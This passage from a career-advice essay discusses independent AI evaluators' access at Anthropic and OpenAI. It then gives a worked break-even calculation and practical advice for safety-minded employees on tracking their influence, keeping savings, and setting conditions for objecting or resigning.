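Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It cannot veto METR's findings, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

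For METR's first report under close access, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a broader range than the categories it had described in October. METR had noted few important redactions in the spring report.

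A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, because they could help competitors move faster. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to the committee that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

METR still told the public something that Anthropic had not. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97. An employee who noticed the difference would normally have had no right to publish it.

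Bot Mutiny dates the start of METR's visit to August 12, almost four weeks before Coxon resigned. If that is right, Anthropic was already opening up to METR when he resigned, and he probably deserves less credit for the October arrangement than the order of the announcements suggests.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's and that OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with concerns may therefore decide not to share them. OpenAI replied that assessors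 can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from reaching a definite finding.

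Assessors also depend on the companies they assess. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw, and social ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially, but friendships are much harder to rule out. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support such evaluators, which might strengthen their position.

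All three assessors in the table can say publicly when redactions have affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its full findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch. Few employees have such direct access to people with that power. Someone who mainly wants to find and report problems may therefore have more influence as an assessor than as an employee. Someone who wants to fix faulty training tasks, however, needs to work at the company.

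The order in which a person takes these jobs can matter too. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and evaluators may worry about a candidate who used to work at a frontier company, especially one who still owns its shares. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on cool-off periods, so a person moving between an assessor and the company may have to wait.

### Working out the break-even point

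A candidate can combine these considerations in a simple sum, with every number measured against what the replacement hire would do:

value of the job = direct work + influence − costs

The units below are invented, and acceleration is the only cost.

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work | 10 | 2 |
| Acceleration cost | 4 | 4 |
| Value without influence | 6 | −2 |
| Influence needed to break even | None | 2 |

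Job A is worthwhile even if leaders never listen, and it would still be worthwhile if the candidate had overestimated the value of its direct work by a factor of two. Job B does more harm than good unless its influence is worth more than 2.

In the earlier example, the candidate added only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of changing a decision, so the changed decision would have to be worth about 667 units, or 333 times the direct work in Job B. If the candidate added ten percentage points, it would have to be worth 20 units.

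Job B needs stronger evidence because the case for it depends entirely on the number that is hardest to measure, and a candidate who wants the job has a reason to estimate that number at more than 2. Suppose 100 people consider jobs like B. Influence would be worth 5 in ten of the jobs and nothing in the other 90. Each candidate can tell which kind of job they are considering with 80% accuracy.

Eight of the ten candidates with influential jobs will recognise that their jobs are influential, but 18 of the other 90 will wrongly believe the same of theirs. Only eight of the 26 who expect influence are right, so the average influence of their jobs is about 1.5. That is less than the 2 they need, so as a group they would do harm by joining. If their judgement were 90% accurate, nine would be right and nine wrong, the average would rise to 2.5, and joining would do some good.

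Breaking even is also enough only if the candidate has no better option. If a job at an evaluator would be worth 3, Job A is still better at 6, but the influence in Job B would have to be worth more than 5 for Job B to be the better choice. The downsides also include silence and lost credibility. Someone who agrees with Elmore would rate these as large and influence as near zero, and might then reject Job A too.

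### Staying honest after joining

Someone who accepts a job can check later whether they were right, but only if they prepare before their views and circumstances change. They should start by writing down what influence they expect. An invented entry might read:

> I am taking this job to work on the sabotage tests, and I would take it even if I had no influence on the company. I also hope to change how the company decides which models to test. I think each serious attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding. I will count a change as a success only if I recommended it in writing beforehand. I will review this decision every June and December, and whenever my team is reorganised.

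This doesn't work if the entry is so vague or modest that almost any outcome would satisfy it. A friend who doubts the plan can read the entry and say what would count as failure.

Employees should set dates for their reviews and also hold one after events such as a serious incident, a weakening of the safety framework or a new grant of shares. A yearly review may be too infrequent at a company whose models improve twice as fast as they used to. Employees may postpone a review that falls during a busy launch, and those whose beliefs have drifted may easily pass their own review. A friend outside the company can help by calling the meeting and bringing the original entry.

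Savings make it possible to leave. Spending tends to rise with income, but an employee can live on much less than the salary and keep a year or more of expenses in cash. Company shares are a poor substitute for cash because their price may fall just when the company is in trouble and the employee most wants to go. Even someone with plenty of money can always find a reason to wait for the next batch of shares. Before each batch arrives, employees could ask themselves whether they would take the job today for the salary alone.

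Friends outside the company can notice changes in an employee that colleagues may miss because they have changed in the same way. 80,000 Hours advises people not to rely only on friends whose incomes depend on the company's success. But outside friends cannot judge decisions that the employee must keep confidential, and those who work in AI safety may hope to join the company themselves. An employee may also stop seeing friends who disapprove. At least one outside friend should be someone who would be pleased if the employee quit, and another should know the industry well.

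The employee should record every serious attempt at influence, including what they recommended, who decided, what happened and the reason given. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten would all fail only about 11% of the time, so ten failures would be a good reason to lower the estimate. Two attempts would both fail 64% of the time, so two failures would be almost no reason to lower it. The record can be misleading if the employee claims credit for changes that would have happened anyway, or stops making difficult requests to keep their success rate up. A private copy also has to leave out confidential details, which makes it harder for anyone else to check.

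### Deciding in advance when to object or resign

Ben Todd's advice to write down responses in advance works best when the employee separates reasons to object from reasons to leave. The right conditions differ between people, but they might look like this:

| What happens | First response | When to leave |
|---|---|---|
| The manager moves the employee from safety work to product work | Ask in writing to move back | No date for moving back within three months |
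| Leaders reject a recommendation without giving a reason | Send a written objection to the person who decided | It happens repeatedly and the direct work does not justify the job |
| The company gives a regulator false information | Get legal advice and report it | Leaders continue after learning that it is false |
| The employee can no longer say in public what they believe about the risks | Ask for the restriction to be lifted | The company refuses |

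An employee in Job A should not resign just because leaders ignore them, since the case for taking the job never depended on influence. They should leave if the direct work no longer does enough good to outweigh the job's downsides. An employee in Job B has to leave if they have not gained influence by the date they set, even if they like the work and their colleagues.

Someone deciding whether to stay should compare what they would do in the next year with what they would do elsewhere. The effort of getting hired is in the past and should not count. Trust earned from decision-makers should count, because a successor would need time to rebuild it, but only if the employee plans to use it. If they have saved that trust through three reviews without seriously trying to use it, they may be in Thomson's effectiveness trap.

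The conditions for resigning that an employee sets in advance can fail when each event falls just short of them. A company might weaken a rule a little every few months, never enough in one step to trigger a resignation. The employee should therefore compare the company with how it was when they joined, not at the last review.

People can also rewrite their conditions, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Sometimes they should, because a condition written before joining may turn out to be mistaken. An employee can guard against changing a condition just because it is convenient by telling two outside friends about the new condition and the reason for it, and keeping to the old one for another three months.
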